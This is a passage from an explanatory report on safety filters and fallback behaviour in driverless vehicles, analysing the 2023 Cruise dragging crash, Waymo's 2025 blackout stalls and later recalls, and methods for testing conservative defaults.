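The filter itself may cause a distribution shift. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) points out that other road users adjust to a car that has become more cautious, so data collected before the change no longer describe their behavior. For instance, if the car leaves larger gaps, more drivers may cut in. The paper proposes alternating between driving with the new margins and recalibrating until the margins settle.

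### Thresholds that adapt during a drive

Adaptive conformal inference corrects the threshold after each prediction, without needing to know what has changed. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) uses it with a learned safety filter. The working error rate α_t starts at the target α and then follows the rule

α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if the last score exceeded the threshold and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the speed of adjustment. With a target of 5% and λ = 0.01, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.95 percentage points, which raises the threshold. Each success increases the rate by 0.05 points. The rate is therefore stable when there are 19 successes for every miss.

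Adding up these changes shows that the number of misses can exceed 5% of the steps by at most 5.95, however the conditions change, so 1,000 steps can include at most 55 misses. But the rule does not control when the misses happen, and six could come in a row just after conditions shift. The working rate would then fall below zero, and the threshold would become infinite for about 15 steps. A planner using the threshold as a margin would have to treat every position as possibly occupied, so it would freeze.

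A smaller λ makes the threshold steadier but slower to respond. With λ = 0.001, it would take 53 misses in a row to reach the same point. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) presents a method that also revises earlier predictions using new data, so that coverage returns to its target sooner after a shift.

All these updates require the system to find out whether it was wrong. A car can predict another car's position and check the prediction a moment later. But it cannot learn from a pedestrian it never detects, and after overriding an action it does not find out whether that action would have caused a crash. *When World Models Lie* (2026) applies the rule to the errors a robot's world model makes when predicting the next latent state. The robot can always check these errors, and larger ones make the safety calculation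 more pessimistic.

### Is the backup action safe?

A filter reduces harm only if the backup is less dangerous than the action it replaces. Suppose an unfamiliar object on a motorway gives the learned controller a 1 in 1,000 chance of a crash, while stopping in the lane has a 1 in 100 chance of an equally serious one. Overriding the controller would then make a crash ten times as likely. A filter that relies on a disagreement threshold cannot detect this, because disagreement doesn't measure either risk.

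The backup policy in *Ensemble Quantile Networks* stops the truck only if there is still room to stop before the intersection, since a truck stopped in the middle could cause more collisions. If it is too late to stop, the truck carries out the learned agent's choice, even though the filter has classified that choice as too uncertain.

Zheng and colleagues distinguish between switching to a fallback after the system identifies a problem and keeping several responses available while the situation is unclear. Taş and Stiller's method does the latter for objects that may not exist. A vehicle that switches to braking only after an alarm has to stop in whatever distance remains. Zheng and colleagues' review found that designers mostly use switching for faults inside the vehicle, such as a failed sensor, and increasingly keep several responses available when the uncertainty is about other road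 users.

*Credibility-Aware Learning and Control for Safe USV Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that enlarges the zone around other ships as uncertainty grows and allows for the vessel's need to brake and turn. The zone's shape is meant to leave some safe velocities available. In simulation, the vessel succeeded in 82.0% of runs with ten other ships, more ships than it encountered in training.

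UNISafe uses V to check whether a safe response will remain, since V is positive only if one exists. But V and the fallback policy both come from the same world model, so an error in that model can make a dangerous fallback look safe. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only the detection of unfamiliar predictions, not the safety of the whole system, and that the filter may make matters worse if the robot starts in an unfamiliar state. They therefore added a rule that if the networks also disagree about the fallback action, the robot halts and should ask a human for help.

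Halting a robot arm at a table usually ends the danger, but fallback manoeuvres on the road have themselves caused harm, as with Cruise's driverless taxis in 2023.

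## Fallback actions that caused harm at Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2025

A driverless taxi has nobody on board to take over, so its fallback is usually to stop where it is or pull over. The industry calls the result a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the term requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest possible risk. In San Francisco, a Cruise taxi pulled over in October 2023 when it should have stayed where it was, and Waymo taxis stood at junctions in December 2025 when they should have moved.

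### The Cruise collision

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators after the crash, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) published both reports, with many technical details blacked out. Koopman advises readers to assume that the reports present the company as favourably as possible.

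At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Cruise taxi without passengers and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman began to cross on the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the taxi's lane, but oncoming traffic blocked her way, and she stopped in front of the Nissan.

| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Taxi's speed | Event |
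|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 mph | The woman enters the crosswalk |
| −4.7 | 15 mph | She stops in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 mph | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | 18.4 mph | She lands in the taxi's lane, 6.55 metres before the point of impact |
| −0.25 | 19.1 mph | The software orders braking and steering |
| 0 | 18.6 mph | The taxi's front bumper hits her, but the software records a side impact |
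| 0.23 | Slowing | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 mph | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | Up to 7.7 mph | The taxi begins to pull over with her underneath |
| 5.8 | Slowing | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | 0 mph | The taxi stops for good, about 6 metres further on |

The taxi more than doubled its speed while the woman was crossing its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be gone by the time the taxi arrived. Koopman notes that California law requires drivers to slow down or otherwise take care in that situation. The software checked whether the woman's path or the Nissan's would conflict with the taxi's, but not whether the woman's and the Nissan's paths would conflict with each other.

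Exponent concluded that the taxi might have hit her even if it had reacted to the first collision. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's calculation that a braking command issued 0.78 seconds before the taxi reached her would have prevented the impact. The Nissan had hit her more than two seconds before that command would have been issued.

### How the software chose to pull over

A separate part of Cruise's software detected collisions and chose the response. It used several factors to estimate how likely an injury was, including the type of object and which side of the taxi it had hit. For a frontal impact with a pedestrian, the taxi should have made an emergency stop and stayed there. For a side impact, the software chose an "outermost lane stop", which meant pulling over out of traffic.

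The software had classified the woman only intermittently after the Nissan hit her, but this did not affect the choice because it conservatively treated every object other than a motor vehicle or similarly large object as a pedestrian. It had no equivalent default for uncertainty about where she was. It took her position from the tracking data just before impact, when she was lying so close to the taxi that its lidars could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the taxi instead of in front of it.

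The taxi could still have stayed where it was, because it was already in the outermost lane. But the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the location and looked for another. The taxi moved off about a twentieth of a second after stopping. It would have stayed still if the software had identified the impact location correctly, and probably also if the map had been correct.

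Other evidence suggested that someone was under the taxi. Its anti-lock brakes had reacted when a wheel ran over the pedestrian, and a side camera showed her feet and lower legs until the taxi's final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. Koopman criticises the software for failing to account for a pedestrian who had just disappeared from its tracking data a few feet away.

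If driving off with a person underneath does 10,000 times as much harm as blocking a lane until somebody has checked, the car should stay put when the chance that someone is underneath is above, again, about 0.01%. The chance was far higher than that after the taxi had hit a presumed pedestrian and lost track of her. But the software treated her uncertain location as known and chose the response for a less serious collision.

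Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, but the taxi was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the software should have waited for approval from the centre's staff before moving. He suggests that criticism of earlier Cruise taxis, which had stalled and blocked traffic, may have encouraged the company to clear the lane immediately. If this conjecture is right, an effort to reduce needless stops contributed to a much worse error.

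A monitor for faults in the taxi's own movement eventually ended the manoeuvre. The woman's body resisted the motion, one rear wheel turned at a different rate from the others, and the software switched to a degraded mode that stopped the taxi. According to Koopman's reading of the Quinn Emanuel report, the taxi might otherwise have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

### What the recall changed

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless units. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) says that the same error could occur after a collision with a pedestrian who is low on the ground in the car's path. Cruise updated the collision detection software and says that the new version would have kept the taxi stationary on 2 October. That is a useful minimum test, but it covers only one crash. The remedy did not cover the map, although Exponent had found that the mislabelled lane contributed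 to the taxi's movement.

Cruise installed the update in its supervised test cars and promised to install it in the driverless fleet before it returned to service. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, citing the recall and the end of Cruise's operations.

Cruise also made it harder for regulators to learn that the fallback had caused harm. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed state and federal regulators on 3 October, but Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise did not point it out in the briefings and relied on a video. Connection problems probably made the video hard to follow in three meetings. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

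### Waymo's fleet in a blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, but sometimes a car asks a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests for confirmation came at once that a backlog formed.

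Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid driverless rides. The first lights failed at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable difficulty. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Because the cars wait for an answer, some remained stationary at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

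Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They logged 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the CPUC's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. The car eventually drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo cautions that some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) describes the total as more than 1,500 stalled taxis, but the total counts stops, which averaged about two per car.

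*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. The agency acknowledges that it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from the effects of the outage. The evidence for the ambulance and fire incidents is stronger because the city's dispatch records include times and places.

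Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Waymo told the city that the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed the hotline. The city therefore had trouble reaching the people who could clear stalled cars when it had the most of them to report.

### Why a safe default overloaded the staff

Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote operators it has per car, so this example uses invented numbers. A fleet of 500 cars has 10 remote operators, who each take a minute to answer a request, so they can answer 600 an hour. On an ordinary evening, each car sends a confirmation request once every five hours. That makes 100 requests an hour, and a car usually gets its answer in about a minute.

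In a blackout, each moving car asks twice an hour. The fleet initially makes 1,000 requests an hour, 400 more than the agents can answer. Waiting cars make no new requests, so the backlog levels off once the remaining cars ask only as often as the agents can answer. If N is the number of cars, W the number waiting, r the hourly requests per moving car and m the hourly number of answers, this happens when

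r(N − W) = m, or W = N − m/r.

With these numbers, W = 500 − 600/2 = 200. A new request joins a queue of 200, which takes 20 minutes to clear. About 126 cars are waiting after half an hour and 173 after an hour.

| Invented case | Cars waiting | Time to get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evening | 1 or 2 | About 1 minute |
| Blackout | 200 | 20 minutes |
| Blackout, twice as many cars | 700 | 70 minutes |
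| Blackout, twice as many cars and agents | 400 | 20 minutes |
| Blackout, original fleet, half as many requests per car | About 10 | Just over 1 minute |

Doubling the fleet without adding agents more than triples the number of stuck cars. The original fleet would need 17 agents to keep up with requests during the blackout, although fewer than two are busy on an ordinary evening. Halving the requests, to at most 500 an hour, also prevents the backlog.

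The team of 10 seems more than large enough as long as cars send requests independently. With an average of 100 requests an hour, the total would rarely exceed 130 by chance. A blackout gives all the cars a common cause to send requests at the same time, just as heavy rain can impair two supposedly independent sensors together.

The harm from asking also depends on how many other cars are asking. Suppose a wrong decision to cross does 10,000 times as much harm as waiting at the junction for one minute. A car that expects an answer in a minute should ask if its chance of being wrong is above 0.01%. If the wait is 20 minutes, the threshold rises to 0.2%. A car with a 0.1% chance of being wrong should ask on an ordinary evening and cross during the blackout. A default based only on the car's own uncertainty would make it ask in both cases.

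The real jam was probably worse than this calculation suggests, because stalled cars also block other traffic. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith notes that pictures of the blackout show some robotaxis blocking others. Answering requests in order of arrival may not help if the first car has no room to move. Agents would need to know which car to release first, and Smith suspects this is difficult in a system that treats each car as independent.

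### Waymo's remedy and the critics' proposals

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution during its early deployment and is now adapting them to the size of its fleet. It has set up internal alerts for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals, so staff can intervene sooner. It can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company said it had also created a triage system for operational problems and given its hotline staff more training.

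Information about an outage can justify higher confidence that a traffic light is dark. Suppose a dark light is 20 times as likely to produce a particular camera image as a working light hidden by glare. If 1 light in 1,000 is dark, the chance that this one is dark is about 2%. If half the lights in the area are dark, the same image gives a chance of 95%. But correctly identifying a dark light doesn't establish whether other drivers will stop. Fewer confirmations also give staff fewer chances to catch mistakes, so the remedy may reduce stalls but increase missed hazards.

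Both of Waymo's technical changes deal with dark traffic lights, but another emergency could make the whole fleet uncertain for a different reason. Koopman, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, wants regulators to require proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. Smith points out that if wireless communications had also failed, the cars could not have received remote help. Then m in the queue formula would be zero, and every car that asked for confirmation would remain stuck.

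Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the blackout was an "operational management failure" and did not appear to be a failure of the cars' software. The two are hard to separate, however, because the software determined where the cars waited and for how long. Smith wants the definition of a minimal risk condition to include a minimum standard. He says a system that just pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, should arguably count as level 3 automation instead of level 4. A level 3 system may rely on a person to take over, while a level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition by itself.

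Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, proposes federal regulation of remote operations, including backup capacity for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman favour additional permits once a fleet exceeds a certain size. San Francisco's agencies want companies to prepare emergency plans that scale with the fleet, test them with the city and share data on where cars stop and for how long. The queue calculation supports this emphasis on fleet size, since a team of agents large enough for a small fleet can be badly inadequate when the fleet doubles.

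### What regulators did in 2026

The CPUC questioned Waymo at a conference on 9 January. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company withheld the number of stalled cars as a trade secret. Waymo voluntarily released its figures three weeks later, but told the CPUC that the event raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission's current rulemaking should address. At the March hearing, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, a Waymo representative admitted that the company "did not perform well" during the outage. Waymo still would not say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic or when it would increase its operational capacity.

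The California DMV approved new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Companies must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and local emergency officials may order driverless vehicles out of an area. Companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes of such an order, according to Automotive Fleet. They must also report when vehicles become immobilised, and remote staff must meet training and licensing standards. The emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

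The 30-second rule directly addresses the hotline delays. The order to leave an area is less certain to work, because a car may still be waiting for confirmation or blocked by another car. The DMV can now also restrict the size of a company's fleet, which would reduce the number of cars that can request help at once.

### Checking the fallback before using it

Before a car takes a fallback action, it should check that the action is safe in the current scene. Koopman proposes that after a collision, a car should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is clear, including anyone who may be underneath it. Before waiting for help, a car should check whether it can safely stay where it is for as long as a response may take. At a junction where the traffic lights are out, it could look for a place to pull over before the wait becomes long.

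Developers must also check what happens if many cars use the fallback at once. They can simulate a fleet in which every car faces the same uncertain situation within an hour, while remote staff answer slowly or not at all. Testing one car at a time would not reveal the problem, because each car could cross its junction correctly after a brief confirmation.

The two checks can conflict because both need remote staff. If every car waits for approval after a collision, as Koopman recommends, an earthquake could add many urgent requests to a queue already full of questions about dark traffic lights. Agents would have to answer the collision requests first. The cars would also need different rules for when no answer comes. A car at a dark light could eventually proceed as at a four-way stop if its sensors showed the way was clear, but a car that may have a person underneath would have to stay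 where it is.

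## Waymo's recalls over flooded roads, closed freeway lanes and school buses

During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's taxis blocked junctions because they stopped when they should have moved. Between December 2025 and November 2026, the company also filed five recalls for the opposite failure, in which its cars kept going or set off again when they should have stopped or stayed out. In such a recall, the company notifies NHTSA of a safety defect and its plan to fix it. The recall does not by itself take the cars off the road, and Waymo can update their software remotely.

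| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Stopped or slowed for a bus with its lights flashing, then drove on too early |
| Floods, May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for flood water on faster roads but did not stop |
| Freeway work zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | Drove into work zones at speed |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed lanes and kept driving in them |
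| Police hand signals, November 2026 | 4,488 | Moved off after losing sight of the officer who had stopped them |

A car may drive into a hazard because its software did not recognise the hazard, gave it too little weight, or gave more weight to another precaution. Better detection fixes only the first of these errors.

### Water that the car had detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The flood swept the car away, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*.

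The software had therefore detected the hazard but given it too little weight. Waymo does not explain why in the filing. The software may have underestimated the depth or the harm of entering, or it may have overestimated the danger of stopping. The last explanation is plausible because the recall covers only faster roads, where a stopped car is more likely to be hit from behind. But a car braking gently at 3 m/s² can stop from 40 mph in about 53 metres, so it did not have to brake hard if it detected the water early enough.

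A car that is unsure about an object can often respond gently, but at some point it has to decide whether to stop. Slowing down is enough for a puddle but not for deep water. A conservative default would make the car brake at the last point where it can still stop before the water, unless it has established by then that the water is shallow. Taş and Stiller's planner applies the same condition to objects that may not exist.

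### Getting out of a school bus's way

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo driving around one. NHTSA said the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and down its left side, passing near children getting off. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 similar cases to the agency. In one of them, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

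Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have features that keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A car waiting for a school bus could drive on to clear the path if its software determined that it might be blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The recall covers cars that had stopped or were stopping for the bus, so the software had detected the hazard, but the precaution against blocking priority vehicles outweighed the precaution of staying stopped.

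The features had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour. It began with a release on 20 August 2025 that changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software classified cars as blocking a priority vehicle in situations where it previously had not. A change elsewhere in the system can thus alter how often an unchanged rule applies, and testing the rule on its own would not reveal this.

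The car also required different amounts of evidence for the two precautions. It moved if it was possibly blocking a vehicle, even though flashing lights and a stop arm are strong evidence that it should stay. Blocking a bus wastes some time but driving past one may kill a child, so by the threshold c/(c + L), the car should have moved only if that was almost certainly safe.

Waymo's update ranks the precaution of staying still for a school bus above that of getting out of the way. A fixed ranking is easy to inspect, but it can be wrong in an exceptional case, such as when an ambulance is stuck behind the waiting car. It also covers only the conflicts that engineers have thought of. A system with 20 precautions has 190 pairs that could conflict, and new software can trigger any of these conflicts.

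### Did the school bus remedy work?

Waymo finished installing the update on 17 November 2025. The Austin district later told CBS News (*Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*) that Waymo had received another citation after saying it had fixed the problem. The NTSB is investigating incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, about two months after the update.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents under review happened after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is some evidence of progress, but a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records and pursues it, and schools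 were closed for part of that period.

The agency has not yet determined why the later incidents happened. The ranking may not have worked in every case, or the cars may have passed these buses for a different reason. The original filing gives some reason to suspect other causes. Waymo's engineers found the defect while analysing "increased rates" of passing school buses, so some cars had presumably passed buses before the August release.

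### Closed freeway lanes

The June recall covers two groups of events with partly different causes. In Phoenix, Arizona, one Waymo on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned work zones. Waymo states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars did not recognise the signs. A camera may well have recorded each sign, but the cars still did not detect the hazard.

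On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. In the same filing, Waymo says the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the work zone, or both. It does not say how many of the seven cars had recognised the work zone, or what the other hazards were. Elliot Slade, a passenger who rode through a work zone in May, told CBS News that he remembered construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and that the car sped up. His account suggests that the work zone was easy to see, but it does not show how the software interpreted it.

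Avoiding one hazard can lead a car into another. In an invented example, a car is following a truck that keeps swerving, and there is an empty lane beyond a row of cones. Staying behind the truck carries a 0.5% chance of a crash. Moving over carries a 5% chance if the lane is closed, because there may be workers or machinery ahead, and a 0.1% chance if it is open. The car chooses the action it estimates to be less risky.

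| Error in the software | Estimated chance that the lane is closed | Estimated crash risk in a closed lane | Estimated risk of moving over | Estimated risk of staying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 5% | 4.5% | 0.5% | Stay |
| Does not recognise the closure | 2% | 5% | 0.2% | 0.5% | Move over |
| Underweights the closure | 90% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.5% | Move over |
| Exaggerates the danger from the truck | 90% | 5% | 4.5% | 6% | Move over |

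Three different errors produce the same manoeuvre, so engineers cannot tell them apart from a video of the car and need the software's estimates from the logs. The last error, overstating the danger from a truck, is the most awkward for a designer who wants a cautious car. It is harmless if the car can only respond by slowing down, but not if it can also swerve into a closed lane, because deliberately overstating one hazard makes every alternative look safer by comparison.

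Waymo's remedy addresses more than one of these errors. The first version of the filing that NHTSA published, dated 17 June, described the planned improvements only in general terms. The amended version, dated 2 July, lists better recognition of work zones and a higher priority for them over other freeway hazards. The cars also slow down when they detect that they "may be" in a work zone. This is a conservative default in the strict sense, because it applies before the software is sure. Outside the car, Waymo improved how it identifies planned work zones and gave remote staff more ways to help.

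The problem returned in the autumn, with eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. No collisions or injuries resulted. Waymo attributes the new recall to "unusual circumstances" in which a car may enter a closed lane and continue along it, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. This does not establish whether the cars failed to recognise the closures or gave priority to something else. Either way, continuing along the lane is a second failure, because a car that has entered by mistake can still slow down and look for a way out.

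On 6 November, a Waymo in San Francisco tried to get past police cars that were holding back traffic. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in such a "traffic break", police weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to stop anyone passing while others clear debris or an accident ahead. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. It may have treated the police cars as erratic vehicles to avoid, which would be another case of one precaution undermining another, but neither the police nor Waymo has confirmed this.

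### An officer hidden by traffic

The other November recall followed a collision on 8 May at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. The most detailed public account is *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a summary of Waymo's filing on the car enthusiasts' site AutoSpies. An officer signalled the car to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

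The software had seen the officer's signal and obeyed it, but stopped acting on it too soon. Uber's software in Tempe had similarly discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions when it reclassified her. Waymo's software may have dropped the officer's order once he was out of sight, or it may have kept the order but given more weight to the apparently clear junction. The published accounts fit both explanations.

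A bus passing between the car and an officer does not cancel the officer's order to stop. Suppose these orders last 30 seconds on average and are equally likely to end at any moment. If the car loses sight of the officer for 3 seconds, there is still about a 90% chance the order holds (e^(−3/30)). After a minute, the chance falls to 14%. A sensible default would keep the car still until it sees the officer wave it on, or until enough time has passed to ask a remote employee. Waymo finished updating its cars for this defect on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

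### Keeping the cars away

Until engineers find and fix such a fault, the company or a regulator can stop the cars from operating where or when it might cause harm. This conservative default treats every road or hour in a category as dangerous, so it works even if the sensors would have missed the hazard. But it also stops all the trips that would have been safe.

On the day of the San Antonio flood, Waymo introduced a narrow restriction, changing its maps and weather rules to keep its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. The filing describes this as an interim remedy, and NHTSA wrote to the company that it still had to describe a final one. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Either the April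 rules did not identify the risk of these floods, or the streets were too slow for the rules to apply.

KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. This restriction would need no forecast, but it would cover just over eight hours a day, including both rush hours. Waymo refused because it believed its software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). January's incidents suggest the district had reason to ask for more than a software update. A restriction limited to streets on active bus routes might have prevented many of the same incidents while stopping fewer trips.

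Waymo repeatedly restricted its cars' freeway driving and then allowed it again. After the Phoenix events in April, it limited freeway driving until it had improved how its cars responded to closures. It did so again on 19 May, the day after the seven cars entered the Bay Area work zones. It began installing new software on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. The first of the eight autumn incidents came, at the earliest, a little over three months later. In both cases the company had repaired the faults it knew about, but there may still have been other ways for a car to enter a closed lane.

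On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. It cited the entry of three Waymos into a work zone on Route 101 on 5 November and the traffic break the following day. The department found an "imminent hazard to public safety", the Associated Press reported (Kelety, 2026). The order remains in force until Waymo demonstrates that its corrective actions are effective. The department wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, and will then review whether they may return. It has not announced how many miles or tests would be enough.

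Waymo may still test on California's freeways with a specialist behind the wheel, and its driverless cars continue to use ordinary streets. It also suspended freeway service in its other markets. As of late November, it was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane defect.

Nobody has published the numbers needed to judge whether such a broad restriction is worthwhile. Waymo reported more than half a million trips a week in November. If the figure was similar in October, and if one trip in ten used a freeway (an invented share), the eleven incidents happened over about 290,000 freeway trips, or one in every 26,000. Suppose that 1 in 100 such incidents would kill somebody, and that avoiding freeways adds ten minutes to a trip. The restriction then adds about 50 years of travel time for each death it prevents. Many people would accept that, but if the chance of a death were 1 in 10,000,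 the figure would be 5,000 years. The calculation leaves out crashes on the ordinary streets that the cars use instead.

NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving in October 2024 after four crashes in reduced visibility, caused by conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. The system assists a human driver, who must supervise it, and investigators set out to examine whether it can detect poor visibility and respond appropriately. Waymo can keep its whole fleet off a road from its offices, but a privately owned Tesla has to detect when visibility is too poor for its cameras and warn the driver in time to take over.

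### Waymo's crash statistics

The strongest argument against restricting Waymo's cars is that they seem to crash much less often than human drivers. In December 2025, the company claimed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians in the cities where it operates. By September 2026, it was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes. If a restriction moves passengers into human-driven cars, it could cause more injuries than it prevents.

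These figures are Waymo's own and depend on its choice of a human benchmark. According to NPR, analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* found in federal data that the crash rate per million miles is falling, although accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled last year as the fleet grew. The evidence for ordinary driving is therefore fairly good.

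It is much weaker for floods, work zones and school buses, because rare conditions barely affect an average over all driving. Suppose a driverless car has a tenth of the human crash rate on ordinary roads but is 100 times as likely as a human to crash in conditions that make up 1 mile in 10,000. If humans crash equally often in both, the car's overall crash rate is 11% of theirs. The company could still report 89% fewer crashes, compared with 90% if the rare conditions did not exist. Most of the driving in the December figures also predates November 2025, when Waymo opened freeways to passengers in three of its main markets.

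Crash statistics also omit dangerous acts that don't lead to a crash. They would include none of the eleven closed-lane incidents in the autumn and none of the school bus violations covered by the recall. For school buses, a fairer comparison is with how often human drivers pass them illegally. Waymo's safety board reviewed such rates before deciding on the recall, and the company's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT that the updated cars did better than humans. The recall filing does not include the rates.

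Even if the comparison favoured Waymo, its errors would be distributed differently. When a human misreads a row of cones, usually only that driver makes the mistake, whereas seven Waymos entered the Bay Area's closed lanes on the same day. Cars with the same software are likely to repeat an error wherever they meet the same situation, so a fleet with a low average crash rate can still endanger one road crew several times in a night.

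## How conservative defaults are tested

Recalls reveal a badly set default only after cars have acted on it in traffic, and the conditions in which it matters are too rare to have much effect on average crash rates. Before release, developers therefore have to deliberately create situations that make the system uncertain. They also need to know what was actually on the road or in the water, because they cannot tell from a braking log alone whether a car stopped for a child or a shadow.

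### Scenes in matched pairs

Suppose a tester builds two scenes in which a car approaches the source of a weak radar return at dusk. The speed, road and traffic are the same in both, but the source is a motorcycle in one and a metal plate lying flat in the other. Together, the two runs have four possible outcomes.

| With the motorcycle | With the plate | What the pair shows |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes | Drives on | The car can tell them apart |
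| Brakes | Brakes | The car is cautious and raises a false alarm |
| Drives on | Drives on | The car misses the hazard |
| Drives on | Brakes | The car relies on a misleading cue |

A test with only motorcycles would give the first two cars the same score. The scenes also have to match in everything except the hazard. If all the motorcycles appeared at night and all the plates by day, a car could pass by braking whenever it was dark.

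If the sensor data in the two scenes are identical until the last second, no controller can respond to them differently before then. A fair test therefore compares how well the same early response suits both scenes. Easing off the throttle in both and speeding up again once the plate becomes visible is better than stopping hard in both. Testers should record whether the car braked, how hard it braked, how much time it lost and how close it came to the object.

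### Error curves and the car that never moves

A tester who repeats the pairs at many thresholds gets a curve of missed hazards against false alarms. The golf cart's results at thresholds of 2.5% and 8% are two points on such a curve.

The next table uses a hypothetical detector that gives every return a score. Scores for spurious returns follow a normal distribution, and scores for real hazards follow the same distribution shifted up by two standard deviations, or three with a better sensor. The last two columns give the total harm from 1,000 returns if one of them is real and a miss does 10,000 times as much harm as a needless response, where c is the harm of a needless response.

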